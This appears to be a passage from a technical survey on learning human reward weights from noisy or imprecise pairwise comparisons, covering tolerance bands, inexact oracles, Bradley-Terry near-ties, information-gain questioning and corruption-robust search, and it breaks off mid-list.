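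A fixed tolerance resembles the just noticeable difference in psychophysics, the smallest gap between two stimuli that a person can reliably detect. Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used the just noticeable difference to motivate the same model in *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*. They don't assume that a person would answer differently on a second try, so repeating a question may not help, although it would if the errors were random.

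### Weak separation oracles

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so optimization theory already has oracles with a margin of error. Grötschel, Lovasz and Schrijver, in *Geometric Algorithms and Combinatorial Optimization*, define a weak separation oracle for a convex set K. Given a point c and a number δ > 0, it does one of two things:

- it asserts that c is within a distance δ of K, or
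- it returns a vector g, scaled so that its largest entry has absolute value 1, such that g·z ≤ g·c + δ for every point z at least δ deep inside K.

The cut may therefore miss the queried point slightly, and it may also shave a thin layer off K. (The "weak" oracle in the work on contextual recommendations, which fixes its direction in advance, is unrelated.)

Lee and colleagues use a stricter definition. Their δ-separation oracle returns a half-space that contains all of K, but the boundary may lie up to a distance δ beyond the queried point.

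This second definition fits a tolerant comparison. Suppose the learner asks a central question, so c·(x − y) = 0, and the two outcomes are a distance γ apart in feature space. If the person picks x, then w* lies in the half-space where (x − y)·(w − c) ≥ −δ. The boundary of that half-space is a distance δ/γ from c, so the answer gives a separation oracle with error δ/γ for the one-point target w*.

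### Moving each cut back

If an answer prefers x to y, the search keeps every w with w·(x − y) ≥ −δ, instead of only those with w·(x − y) ≥ 0, so that no answer rules out the true weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* does this by adding δ to each answer's slack in the logarithmic barrier. A reply of "too close to call" adds two parallel constraints, which bound w·(x − y) from above and below.

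In one dimension, a learner that skips the repair loses little accuracy. A false cut lies within δ/γ of w*, and later answers push the search back towards that cut, so the final estimate is off by at most about δ/γ. But the learner would report a very short interval that doesn't contain w*.

In two dimensions the damage can be larger. Suppose two false cuts, each 0.02 from w*, leave a wedge with an angle of 10 degrees, and w* lies directly behind its tip. Every surviving candidate is then at least 0.02/sin 5°, or about 0.23, away from w*.

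The cutting-plane method of Lee and colleagues moves every cut back by at least order ε/√d, so with an oracle error of that size it still needs order d log(dR/ε) queries. With comparisons, ε is then about √d × δ/γ. But when the target is a single point, the theorem guarantees only that the final region is thin in one direction, and the region may still be long in others.

The center-of-gravity search that always cuts across the widest direction avoids this problem, and the learner only has to increase its margin from r to r + δ/γ. When r is about δ/γ, the region's diameter falls to order dδ/γ after order d log(Rγ/δ) answers.

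### A floor on accuracy

Moving the cuts back limits how precisely the learner can locate w*. Suppose a question tests whether w* lies above or below β along some direction. The answer "above" leaves everything above β − δ/γ, and the answer "below" leaves everything below β + δ/γ. Even if the learner gets both answers, it can only narrow w* to a band of width 2δ/γ.

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the band is 0.04 wide. A learner that bisects an interval of length L is left with an interval of length L/2 + 0.02 after each answer. An interval of length 1 shrinks to 0.52, 0.28, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.07 over the first five answers, and to 0.041 after ten. Once the interval is 0.04 long, a question at its midpoint removes nothing.

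No cleverer method can avoid this floor. Take two possible weight vectors w₁ and w₂ that are 2δ/γ apart, and let m be the point halfway between them. Suppose the person answers every question as if their weights were m. If they pick x over y, then m·(x − y) ≥ 0. As long as the outcomes are at most γ apart,

w₁·(x − y) = m·(x − y) + (w₁ − m)·(x − y) ≥ −(δ/γ) × γ = −δ.

The same holds for w₂, so the tolerance permits every answer under either vector. The learner can't tell the two vectors apart, and its estimate is off by at least δ/γ for one of them. In the example, that error is at least 0.02, however many questions the learner asks.

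With more weights, the errors along different axes combine. Attribute-wise binary search with shifted cuts ends with a box whose sides are about 2δ/γ long, if the outcomes in each question differ by γ along the axis it tests. With ten weights, the center of the box can be 0.06 from w*, which is a substantial error because the weights add up to 1 and so average only 0.1.

Zilberstein and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and γ to 0.3, which makes the band 0.067 wide. Their analytic-center phase stops early only if the region's diameter falls to 0.05/√6, or about 0.020. If a person answers exactly according to w* and never says a pair is too close to call, the shifted cuts keep every possible weight vector within 0.033 of w*, so the diameter can't fall that far. Such a person therefore always ends up in the second phase, sieving.

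### Asking about larger differences

The band gets narrower if the outcomes are further apart. Suppose the traveler values a minute at 40 cents but can't reliably compare trips whose values differ by less than $1. Questions about saving ten minutes can leave any value between 30 and 50 cents possible. Questions about saving 50 minutes narrow the range to between 38 and 42 cents.

The features limit how far apart the outcomes can be, because they can't be negative in Zilberstein and colleagues' central questions. With two features and equal weights, the outcomes can be about 1.4 apart. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they can be only about 0.22 apart, because each outcome must have a large amount of the unimportant feature to make up for a small loss of the important one. The band is then at least six times as wide as with equal weights.

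The tolerance may also grow with the size of the outcomes. Under the Weber-Fechner law, which Ajtai and colleagues cite, the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of the stimuli. If the traveler's tolerance rises from $1 to $5 when the trade is five times as large, the range is again 30 to 50 cents. Ajtai and colleagues get a constant tolerance by measuring stimuli on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't help a learner with a linear reward, because the logarithm of a weighted sum is not a weighted sum.

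A small δ may not describe people well. In the transplant study, the learned weights agreed with 77.5% of participants' validation answers at a tolerance of 0.01, and with 91.2% at a tolerance of 0.1. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the learned weights. But if δ had to be 0.1, the band for γ = 0.5 would be 0.4 wide, too wide to be useful.

### Errors that add up along a chain

Each inference that sieving draws can increase the error. In the earlier example, the learner inferred that someone who prefers saving 40 minutes to saving 20 minutes and $10 would also prefer it to saving $20. With a tolerance of δ, the person's answer shows only that 20 minutes are worth at least $10 minus δ, and doubling this gives at least $20 minus 2δ for 40 minutes.

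In general, if y is the top of the person's ranking, sieving discards an outcome x by writing y − x as a sum of ranked differences with nonnegative coefficients. Each difference can be wrong by up to δ, so the total error can be as large as δ times the sum of the coefficients. If the coefficients are large, even a tiny tolerance can make the learner discard an outcome much better than y.

Zilberstein and colleagues therefore require the coefficients to add up to at most B. They prove that a discarded outcome is then better than y by at most ε_env + Bδ, where ε_env is the slack in the test for whether y − x is such a sum. The learner can infer less under this rule, so the original bound on the number of questions no longer applies.

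The study set B to 4, so Bδ is 0.04 when δ = 0.01. By the earlier formula for vectors of length 1, a loss of 0.04 in value corresponds to a distance of √(2 × 0.04), or about 0.28, from the true direction, compared with the study's target of 0.05. The bound covers only one elimination, and losses from several rounds can add up.

The method did better than this in simulations that used six weights and added a random error between −δ and δ to each comparison. Even at δ = 0.1, the hybrid's estimate was less than 0.35 from the true direction. Its error was 30% lower than that of attribute-wise binary search, which was the most sensitive to noise. Random errors partly cancel, though, so these simulations don't test the worst case.

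Sorting can also accumulate errors. Ajtai and colleagues describe a list in reverse order, with neighboring values exactly δ apart. Bubble sort compares only neighbors, so the person's answers can leave the list unchanged. The worst of n items then stays in first place, although its value is (n − 1)δ lower than the best item's. Mergesort, which Zilberstein and colleagues use, can put items in the wrong order even when their values differ by δ log₂ n.

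A round-robin tournament, which compares every pair and ranks items by their number of wins, limits this error to 2δ. If x is better than y by more than 2δ, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x has more wins. No deterministic method can guarantee a smaller error. If the person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, whichever item the method picks could be 2δ worse than another.

Ajtai and colleagues also reach an error of 2δ with at most 4n^(3/2) comparisons, or about 14,500 for the earlier sample of 236 profiles. A full tournament takes about 27,700 and ordinary sorting about 1,600, so reaching the smaller error takes about nine times as many comparisons as ordinary sorting.

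### General theorems about inexact oracles

Optimization researchers have proved, in a more general setting, that cutting-plane methods tolerate small errors. The learner searches for the minimum of a convex function f, which could be the negative of a person's reward over possible outcomes. It receives an approximate value and gradient of f at each point it queries.

Usmanova, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Projection Onto Convex Smooth Constraints*, analyzed cutting planes over a region that fits in a box with sides of length R. They state their result for maximizing a concave function, which is equivalent. They assume that:

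- values are accurate to within ε,
- gradients are accurate to within ε/(R√d),
- the learner has an exact separation oracle for the region it searches, and
- the set of points within ε of the optimum contains a small ball.

The best queried point is then within 4ε of the optimum, and finding it takes the same order of queries as with exact answers. In the proof, if no cut removes a point within ε of the optimum, the usual volume argument applies. If a cut does remove such a point, the gradient at the queried point must have been almost useless for improving on it, so the queried point was already within 2ε of the optimum. Choosing among the queried points by their approximate values can add another 2ε to the error.

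The learner may also want to know how accurate its answer is. Gladin, Gasnikov and Dvurechensky (2023), in *Accuracy Certificates for Convex Minimization with Inexact Oracle*, let it compute this from its own record. They assume that values are accurate to within δ and that each gradient g at a queried point x satisfies

f(y) ≥ f(x) + g·(y − x) − δ for every y in the region.

The learner's solution is a weighted average of the points it queried. It chooses the weights by solving a linear program, which also gives an upper bound on the error that would hold if the oracle were exact. The true error is at most this bound plus the tolerance δ, however many queries the learner makes.

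Kerger, Molinaro and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Transfer Theorem for Convex Optimization Algorithms Using Inexact First-order Oracles*, prove that any algorithm that uses values and gradients can run unchanged on inexact ones, with a bounded increase in error. They assume that values are accurate to within η and gradients to within η/(2R), where R is now the radius of a ball that contains the minimum. Inexact replies might not fit any convex function, so a wrapper adjusts them until they fit one close to f. After T queries, the added error is at most 4ηT. The result is general, but the error bound grows with the number of queries. To guarantee an added error of at most 0.04 over 100 queries, η must be at most 0.0001.

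### Can people supply what the theorems need?

A single comparison gives neither a value nor a gradient. Ratings could give approximate values if a person used one fixed scale and the error in the ratings had a known limit. To give a gradient, a person would have to state what a small change in each feature is worth, such as 40 cents for a minute. If the reward is linear, these numbers are the weights, so one reply would end the search. The theorems are therefore mainly useful when the reward is nonlinear.

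A person who pushes a robot gives a direction within 90 degrees of the gradient, which is much less accurate than these theorems require. Scheinberg and Xiong's method comes closer to meeting the requirement, since it estimates the gradient's direction from many comparisons and a cut uses only the direction. But the method compares outcomes that are a small distance h apart. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the rewards of two outcomes less than δ apart differ by less than the tolerance δ, and the learner gets no information from the answer. In the earlier example with ten features, h could be at most about r/2,400. With r = 1, a tolerance above about 0.0004 would make all of these comparisons useless.

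The last step in Usmanova and colleagues' method is easier for people because the learner only needs to pick the best queried point. A round-robin tournament among those points picks one that is at most 2δ worse than the best.

Kerger and colleagues also allow an approximate separation oracle, but their theorem never covers a false answer to a central question, however small δ is. Their oracle can tilt a hyperplane slightly, whereas a person answering within a tolerance can name the wrong side of it. Suppose the target is a ball of radius ρ around w*, inside a larger ball of radius R. If the answer puts w* on the wrong side of a hyperplane through c, correcting it means changing the hyperplane's unit normal by at least ρ/(2R), but the theorem allows a change of at most ρ/(4R).

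### When preferences are curved

Singer and Vondrák proved lower bounds for convex optimization with an oracle that returns slightly wrong values. *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2023) describes these bounds as information-theoretic, which means that more computing power can't overcome them. It also gives the threshold that Li and Risteski later found for functions with slope at most M. To get within ε of the optimum in d dimensions, the errors can be at most about

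max{ε²/(√d MR), ε/d},

up to logarithmic factors. Above this threshold, a number of queries polynomial in d isn't enough in the worst case. For ten features, ε = 0.01 and MR = 1, the values must be accurate to about 0.001. For 100 features, they must be accurate to about 0.0001. The threshold applies to fixed errors, which stay the same when the learner repeats a query, and not to random noise.

These limits also apply to comparisons. A learner with values accurate to within δ can use them to compare any two outcomes, and the comparison is correct whenever the true values differ by more than 2δ. Any method that finds the optimum efficiently from such comparisons would also do so from the inaccurate values, using two values per comparison. So if δ is too large to find the optimum efficiently from the values, it is also too large to do so from these comparisons.

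Linear rewards avoid this problem because the same weights apply everywhere, so a learner can ask about outcomes that are far apart. With curved preferences, the trade-offs far from the best outcome can differ from those near it, so the learner eventually has to ask about outcomes close to the best one, which are the hardest for a person to tell apart.

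## Random mistakes and near-ties

People also make mistakes on easy questions, for example by misreading a fare or pressing the wrong button. The simplest model assumes that each answer is wrong with the same probability p < 1/2, independently of the others. A learner can overcome these errors by asking moderately more questions. It needs far more questions when errors become more likely as the two outcomes get closer in value, because a cutting-plane search leads directly to close comparisons.

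### Asking again and counting votes

The learner can ask each question R times and go with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the majority is wrong to exp(−2R(1/2 − p)²), so a failure probability of η takes at most

R = ln(1/η) / (2(1/2 − p)²)

repeats, rounded up. If a search has n questions and the learner allows each a failure probability of η/n, then all the majorities are right with probability at least 1 − η. In that case every guarantee for exact answers applies without change.

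Attribute-wise binary search needed at most 72 exact answers for ten weights and ε = 0.01. Suppose each answer is false with probability p = 0.2, and the learner accepts a 5% risk of failure. The formula gives 41 repeats per question, but exact binomial probabilities show that 23 are enough, for a total of 1,656 answers. At p = 0.4, the formula would give nine times as many repeats, because p is a third as far from one half and the count grows with the inverse square of that distance.

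Most questions don't need all their repeats. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a method in which the learner repeats a question until one option leads by a fixed number of votes. At p = 0.2, each vote added to the lead multiplies the odds that the leading option is correct by four, so a lead of six is enough here. The correct option's lead grows by 0.6 votes per answer on average, so a question takes about ten answers and the whole search about 720.

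### Reweighting candidates instead of discarding them

Repetition treats each question as a separate problem. Noisy binary search instead lets later answers correct earlier ones. The learner gives every candidate a weight and never removes any. (These weights express how plausible a candidate is, and are separate from the reward weights.) With an assumed error rate q, the search repeats three steps:

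1. Ask the question that divides the total plausibility in half.
2. Multiply the plausibility of each candidate that agrees with the answer by 1 − q, and that of every other candidate by q.
3. Rescale so that the total is 1.

If q = p, this is Bayes' rule. If q = 0, it is ordinary bisection.

For example, suppose q = 0.2 and the traveler with two weights has a true a of 0.286. At the first question, a = 0.5, the traveler picks the faster trip on a whim. The learner now places 80% of the plausibility above 0.5 and asks next at 0.6875, where a minute is worth $2.20. The traveler correctly picks the slower trip, and does so again at the next question, at 0.570. The halfway point then moves to 0.488, which is below 0.5 and so in the half that a cutting-plane search would have discarded permanently.

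Burnashev and Zigangirov analyzed a version of this method in 1974. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, give their bound: after n answers, the chance that the method's final interval of width t misses the target is at most (1/t) exp(−n(1/2 − p)²). It therefore takes

n = ln(1/(tη)) / (1/2 − p)²

answers to bring that chance down to η. The logarithms for accuracy and reliability are added here, whereas with repetition they are multiplied.

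Gu and Xu determined the best possible number of answers, up to lower-order terms. To find one of N intervals with failure probability η, a learner needs on average

(1 − η) log₂ N / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/η) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)),

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the most information, in bits, that one answer can carry. At p = 0.2 this is 0.278 bits. Ten exact answers are enough to find one interval in 1,000. With one false answer in five and a 5% failure rate, a fixed majority vote takes 150 answers, stopping early takes about 67 on average, and the formula gives about 41.

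Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, extended the method to half-spaces in any dimension. His learner keeps a finite list of N candidates and chooses questions that split their total plausibility as evenly as possible, with some randomization. If q is larger than p, the chance of picking the wrong candidate after n answers is at most N exp(−λn), where λ depends only on p and q. At p = 0.2, the best choice of q makes λ = 0.05, so with ten trillion candidates, about 660 answers reduce this bound to 5%. In general, the number of answers needed is of order d log(1/ε), as with exact answers.

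The computation is less practical, since a list for ten weights at ε = 0.01 would need trillions of entries. The proof also assumes that w* is on the list. If w* lies between two entries, even the closest entry predicts the wrong answer to some questions.

Some tasks need the extra logarithmic factor that comes with repeating questions. In *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, Gu, Li and Xu (2026) study computations on n hidden yes-or-no facts when each reading may be false. Finding out whether at least one fact is true takes order n readings, as it does without errors, but finding out whether the number of true facts is even takes order n log n. They prove a lower bound of order I log I for every such function, where I is the average number of facts that would change the result if flipped. Searching for weights doesn't need the extra factor, but a learner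 would need it to count exactly how many of n responses a person objects to.

### When the person repeats the mistake

All of these methods assume that a repeated question gets an independent answer. But a person may remember their first answer, or misread the same line each time. If one question in 20 gets the same wrong answer every time, the chance that all 72 cuts are right is 2.5%, however often the learner repeats each question.

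Rewording a question can help correct random mistakes. Under a linear reward, only the difference between the outcomes matters, so questions with different numbers can make the same cut. For example, the learner can ask about 20 minutes for $16 against 30 minutes for $10, and later about 50 minutes for $26 against 60 minutes for $20. If the traveler got the first question wrong by misreading a number, the second answer may well be correct. If the traveler always overlooks changes of trains, this kind of rewording won't help, because the error is a consistent bias rather than random noise.

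Errors can also be independent between pairs but fixed for each pair, so that repeating a question gives the same answer. Gu and Xu note that an algorithm can't reliably sort a whole list correctly if it can compare each pair only once. They cite an algorithm by Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues that still finds an approximate order. For error rates below 1/16, it puts every item in a list of n within order log n places of its true position, because each item takes part in many comparisons. A reward learner can similarly replace exact repeats with slightly different cuts, provided that the person doesn't make the same mistake on all of them.

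### Central cuts turn into near-ties

A constant error rate is unrealistic for comparisons, since people rarely pick a trip that is clearly worse but often hesitate between two that are almost equally good. The Bradley-Terry model captures this by giving the probability of picking x over y as

1 / (1 + exp(−β w*·(x − y))),

where the sensitivity β measures how strongly the choice responds to a difference in value. A pair with equal values gets a coin flip.

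Now suppose the learner cuts through its current center c, which is a distance ε from w*. Since c·(x − y) = 0,

w*·(x − y) = (w* − c)·(x − y) ≤ εD,

where D is the largest distance in feature space between two outcomes the learner can show. The logistic curve has slope 1/4 at zero, so the chance of a right answer is at most about

1/2 + βDε/4.

Every improvement in the center therefore makes the next answer less reliable. Putting this probability into the formula for repeats gives about 8 ln(1/η)/(βDε)² repeats for a single question. Each time the error halves, the next question needs four times as many repeats, so the last question accounts for about three quarters of all the answers along one axis. The total grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

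The table uses βD = 10, which means the person answers correctly 99.3% of the time when the difference in value is D/2. The table also assumes the best case, in which x − y points directly along the remaining error. The number of repeats is calculated from Hoeffding's inequality with 95% confidence.

| Distance ε from c to w* | Chance of a right answer | Repeats | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
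| 0.2 | 0.88 | 11 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 28 | 0.16 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 100 | 0.044 bits |
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 600 | 0.007 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.525 | 2,400 | 0.0018 bits |

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of repeats needed, which is actually about 43 at ε = 0.05 and 1,080 at ε = 0.01. This is still a 25-fold increase for five times the accuracy. The logarithmic count is a reasonable guide only when ε is larger than about 1/(βD), which is 0.1 here.

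A near-tie can also come up early, if w* lies close to one of the first hyperplanes. No number of repeats will then settle the vote reliably, but the learner can still use the result. In Ge and colleagues' noisy version of attribute-wise binary search, if the vote stays close to half and half, the learner concludes that w* is near the hyperplane and stops searching along that axis.

The paper's method repeats each question on the order of 1/(p₀ − 1/2)² times, where p₀ is the chance of a right answer at a distance of ε/√(d − 1). For the logistic curve with β = 1, this is about 16(d − 1)/ε² times. A corollary in the paper simplifies this number to order √d/ε, which is too low.

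### No choice of questions avoids 1/ε²

Cutting somewhere else to avoid near-ties doesn't change the rate. Take two possible weight vectors that are 2ε apart. For any question, the log-odds of the answer under the two vectors differ by at most 2βDε. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how well an answer distinguishes the two vectors on average, is then at most (2βDε)²/8. Telling them apart with 95% reliability requires a total divergence of about 2.65. With βD = 10 and ε = 0.01, each answer contributes at most 0.005, so every method needs at least 530 answers for a single unknown.

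With several weights, the learner has to divide its answers among the directions. A standard calculation with Fisher information shows that an unbiased estimate of d − 1 free weights with a typical error of ε takes at least

4(d − 1)²/(βDε)²

answers. For ten weights, βD = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 32,400, compared with a minimum of 42 when every answer is exact. At ε = 0.05 it is about 1,300.

The same calculation shows that near-ties can be useful questions. The information an answer provides about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the chance of picking the first option, and to the squared length of x − y. For a given length of x − y, a 50:50 question is therefore the most informative, and a question with an obvious answer gives the learner almost no information. But even the best question reveals little about a small error in the weights.

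Castro and Nowak prove the 1/ε² rate for a single threshold without assuming a logistic curve. They assume that the gap between the error rate and one half shrinks like |x − θ|^(κ − 1) as a question x approaches the threshold θ. If κ = 1, the error rate stays below one half by a fixed margin, and the learner's error shrinks exponentially with the number of answers n. If κ = 2, the probability of a given answer is roughly linear in x near the threshold, as it is under Bradley-Terry. Their bounds on prediction error then imply that the error in the threshold shrinks like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Castro and Nowak expect κ = 2 to be the most likely case in practice, since small random errors in the features smooth out any jump in the probability.

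To reach this rate, the learner runs the Burnashev-Zigangirov method on three grids of questions, each shifted slightly from the others. The true threshold can be very close to a point on at most one grid, so the other two contain no extreme near-ties. The learner accepts a location if two of the three results agree.

Karp and Kleinberg (2007) studied a related problem in which the learner only has to find a question that the person answers each way close to half the time. With N questions in order and a margin of g around one half, this takes on the order of (log N)/g² answers. Under Bradley-Terry, g is about βDε/4, so the count again grows like 1/ε². Karp and Kleinberg's two methods avoid the extra log log N factor of plain repetition, but Gretta and Price (2023) estimate in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* that the better one beats repetition only when N is above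 about 10^(10^11). In an experiment with a billion possible positions, repetition used 2.3 times as many answers as Gretta and Price's own method.

The near-tie problem also reduces the advantage of choosing questions. With exact answers, choosing the questions reduced the number of answers needed from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). With Bradley-Terry errors, a learner can fit the weights to random pairs by maximum likelihood. A theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, which Ge and colleagues cite, shows that this also takes order 1/ε² answers if the pairs vary in every direction. Good questions can still reduce the number of answers by a large factor, but that factor no longer grows as ε shrinks. If the learner doesn't know the shape of the error curve, choosing questions still improves the rate, because Castro and Nowak's bounds imply order 1/ε³ answers for a single threshold when the questions are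 random.

Random errors let the learner measure the size of a difference in value as well as its sign, which is all that exact answers reveal. If a person picks the better trip 73% of the time, the model implies that β times the difference in value is about 1. Even pairs in which one trip is both faster and cheaper now give the learner some information, though they gave none when every answer was exact. But this relies on the logistic formula being right.

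A search for the best outcome has the same difficulty. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) considers comparisons that become less reliable as the two values get closer. If each judgment has Gaussian error, every method needs at least order d/ε² comparisons to find an outcome whose value is within ε of the best. The paper's own method, which improves one coordinate at a time, takes order d³/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

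Here ε measures value. Near a smooth optimum, the loss in value is proportional to the square of the distance from it, so finding the best settings of a prosthetic leg to within a distance r takes order d/r⁴ comparisons. A user who only wants a comfortable leg doesn't need settings that precise.

### Questions that are easier to answer

A learner can't change the rate by choosing different questions, but it can avoid wasting answers. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows only that a person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 meters per second. If the robot chooses its question to halve this range, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, which the person can hardly tell apart.

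They trace the problem to the volume-removal rule that Sadigh and colleagues used. When answers are random, an answer makes each candidate less plausible without eliminating it. If a candidate gives the chosen option probability P, the rule counts 1 − P of that candidate as removed. With two options, the expected removal is the average of 1 − P² − (1 − P)² over the candidates. This is at most 1/2, reached when P = 1/2 for every candidate. A question that shows the same trajectory twice meets this condition, so it gets the highest possible score. The rule works in practice because the optimizer usually stops at another local maximum.

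Bıyık and colleagues instead maximize the information gain,

H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w),

where H is the entropy in bits. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is small when the person would find the question easy. Two identical trajectories score 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose the candidates fall into two equal groups that favor different options. If people in both groups answer correctly 90% of the time, the question is worth 0.53 bits. If they are right only 52.5% of the time, it is worth 0.0018 bits, almost 300 times less, although both questions split the candidates evenly.

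In a follow-up with simulated and real users, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reported that volume removal led to more wrong answers and slower learning than information gain. The difference in wrong answers was largest in the early questions. That fits the theory, because easy questions that also divide the candidates exist only while the candidates are far apart. With βD = 10, once all the candidates are within 0.01 of the center, no available question provides more than about 0.0018 bits. Information gain then selects near-ties too, with the largest contrast available.

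Bıyık and colleagues also give the method a sensible stopping rule. They subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per question and βD = 10, the robot would stop by the time its candidates were within about 0.024 of the center.

Larger contrasts help, as with a fixed tolerance, and here the number of answers needed falls with the square of D. If a traveler values a minute at 40 cents and has a sensitivity of 0.5 per dollar, the learner might want to know whether a minute is worth more than 38 cents. When it offers to save ten minutes for $3.80, the options differ in value by 20 cents and the traveler answers correctly 52.5% of the time, so the learner needs about 2,400 repeats. When it offers to save 50 minutes for $19, the difference is $1, the traveler is right 62% of the time, and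 100 repeats are enough. The Weber-Fechner law could cancel this advantage too.

The learner can also let people say that a pair is too close to call, as Bıyık and colleagues do with an "About Equal" answer. If people used this answer with perfect consistency, it would restore the logarithmic count. Suppose the traveler says "about equal" whenever the options differ by less than $1. The traveler then gives this answer to an offer to save 50 minutes at any price between $19 and $21. The learner can find both ends of that range by bisection without knowing the $1 threshold in advance. The midpoint, $20, gives exactly 40 cents a minute. But if the traveler's threshold varies from one answer to the next, the two ends blur and the count grows like 1/ε² again.

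People can also give answers that carry more information than a plain choice. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) studies sliders that show how strongly a person prefers one trajectory, and labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". But Jamieson and colleagues prove that, when searching for the best outcome, even numerical scores can't improve on order d/ε² if they contain random errors of a fixed size.

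## False answers in any pattern

Majority votes and reweighting correct random mistakes because chance spreads them out. False answers can also come in clusters, for example when a tired person clicks the left option ten times in a row, or when someone wants the learner to fail and lies where it does the most harm. To cover all such cases, we can drop every assumption about which answers are false and use only the corruption count C, the number of false answers in the whole search.

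### One false cut is permanent

A single false answer makes a cutting-plane method discard w*, and no later step adds it back. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, states this as a lemma that also covers nonlinear rewards.

Later true answers don't reveal an earlier false one. Each central cut passes through the interior of the region and leaves candidates on both sides, so the region never becomes empty. If the traveler gets the first question wrong and the next nine right, the learner narrows a to between 0.5 and 0.501. It then reports that a minute is worth almost exactly a dollar, although the true value is 40 cents.

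In higher dimensions too, the final estimate ends up on a false cut. Both ends of the segment from any surviving candidate to w* agree with every true answer, so the whole segment does, and it can leave the region only through the hyperplane of a false answer. If the region shrinks to a point, that point lies on a false hyperplane, and the error is at least the distance from w* to that hyperplane. A false answer to an easy question can therefore do much more damage than a false answer to a near-tie. An early cut that still borders the region when it is tiny is suspicious, and the learner can ask that question again, although a person who lied on purpose can repeat the lie.

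If C, the maximum number of false answers in the whole search, is known, the learner can avoid the problem by repeating each question until it has received the same answer C + 1 times. Each question then needs C + 1 true answers, so n questions take at most n(C + 1) + C answers, including the false ones. Attribute-wise binary search uses 72 questions, so with C = 5 it takes at most 437 answers.

### Guessing a number despite lies

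In the 1970s, Stanislaw Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between 1 and n if up to C answers may be lies. Mathematicians now call this the Rényi-Ulam game.

A counting argument gives a lower bound. With q questions, each number is compatible with one sequence of answers for every possible choice of which answers are lies. If the learner must always be right, no sequence can be compatible with two numbers, so

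n × (number of ways to choose at most C of q answers) ≤ 2^q.

For n = 1,000, this requires at least 10 questions with no lies, 14 with one lie, 18 with two and 27 with five. Each lie adds three or four questions to the bound. With five lies, repeating every question until one answer has come up six times could take 65 questions.

Rivest, Meyer and colleagues found that log₂ n + C log₂ log₂ n + O(C log₂ C) questions are enough. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) describes the strategy as a form of halving. The learner lists every combination of a number and a set of lies that fits the answers so far, and each question splits the list. A number drops out only when it has contradicted more than C answers. The strategy takes exponential computing time, but counting contradictions also works for reward weights.

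### Waiting until a cut is safe

Krishnamurthy and colleagues added adversarial errors to contextual search, the prediction problem faced by the rail app that can vary only the surcharge. An adversary chooses every package and can give any answer in C of the T rounds. It sees the learner's earlier guesses, but the learner doesn't know C or which answers are false.

Lobel and colleagues' projected-volume algorithm cuts after every informative answer, so a single false one can remove w*. Krishnamurthy and colleagues delay the cut. If the learner knows C, their method works as follows, leaving aside its treatment of thin directions:

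1. Set each surcharge to the package's value at the same center c, and record the answers without cutting.
2. Protect every weight vector that contradicts at most C of these answers. Only false answers contradict w*, so it is always protected.
3. After 2d(d + 1)C + 1 answers, find a hyperplane that passes close to c and has all the protected vectors on one side. Discard the other side and compute a new center.

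The proof that such a hyperplane exists uses 2d landmarks around c, one a small step forward and one a small step back along each axis. Every answer's hyperplane passes through c, so every answer contradicts at least one landmark. After 2d(d + 1)C + 1 answers, more than (d + 1)C of them must contradict the same landmark.

The convex hull of the protected vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. By Carathéodory's theorem, each point in the hull is a weighted average of at most d + 1 protected vectors. An answer that rules out this average must also rule out at least one of those vectors, so a point in the hull contradicts at most (d + 1)C answers. The landmark with more than (d + 1)C contradictions therefore lies outside the hull, and a hyperplane can separate it from the protected vectors.

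With ten weights and one false answer, each cut takes 221 answers. A learner that writes its own questions could repeat one question and cut after at most three answers. The learner here needs so many more because the packages keep changing direction. In two dimensions, a hyperplane it has already asked about can serve as the safe cut, but in three, Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that there may be no safe cut parallel to any earlier question, however many answers the learner collects.

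If C, the number of false answers, is unknown, the algorithm runs about log T copies of the method and sends each question to copy j with probability 2^(−j). A copy with a large j sees few questions, and so few false answers. When C is at most 2^j, copy j receives no more than one false answer on average, so with high probability it is enough for the copy to tolerate about log T false answers. Every cut made by a copy with a larger j also applies to the copies with smaller j, which removes wrong candidates that those copies may have settled on.

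The ε-ball loss is 1 whenever the guess is off by ε or more, so the total counts the mistakes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues bound this total by order d³(C + log T), times further logarithmic factors. They prove bounds of the same form for the absolute loss (the size of the error) and the pricing loss (the revenue a seller misses). A simpler method based on gradient descent has a total absolute loss of order √T + C. The √T term remains even if every answer is true, and the method doesn't extend to the pricing loss, where a price slightly too high loses the whole sale.

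### Lowering a density instead of cutting

Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, got rid of the candidate region altogether. Their learner spreads a density over all possible weight vectors, starting with the same value everywhere in a ball of radius 1. When a package arrives, the learner does three things:

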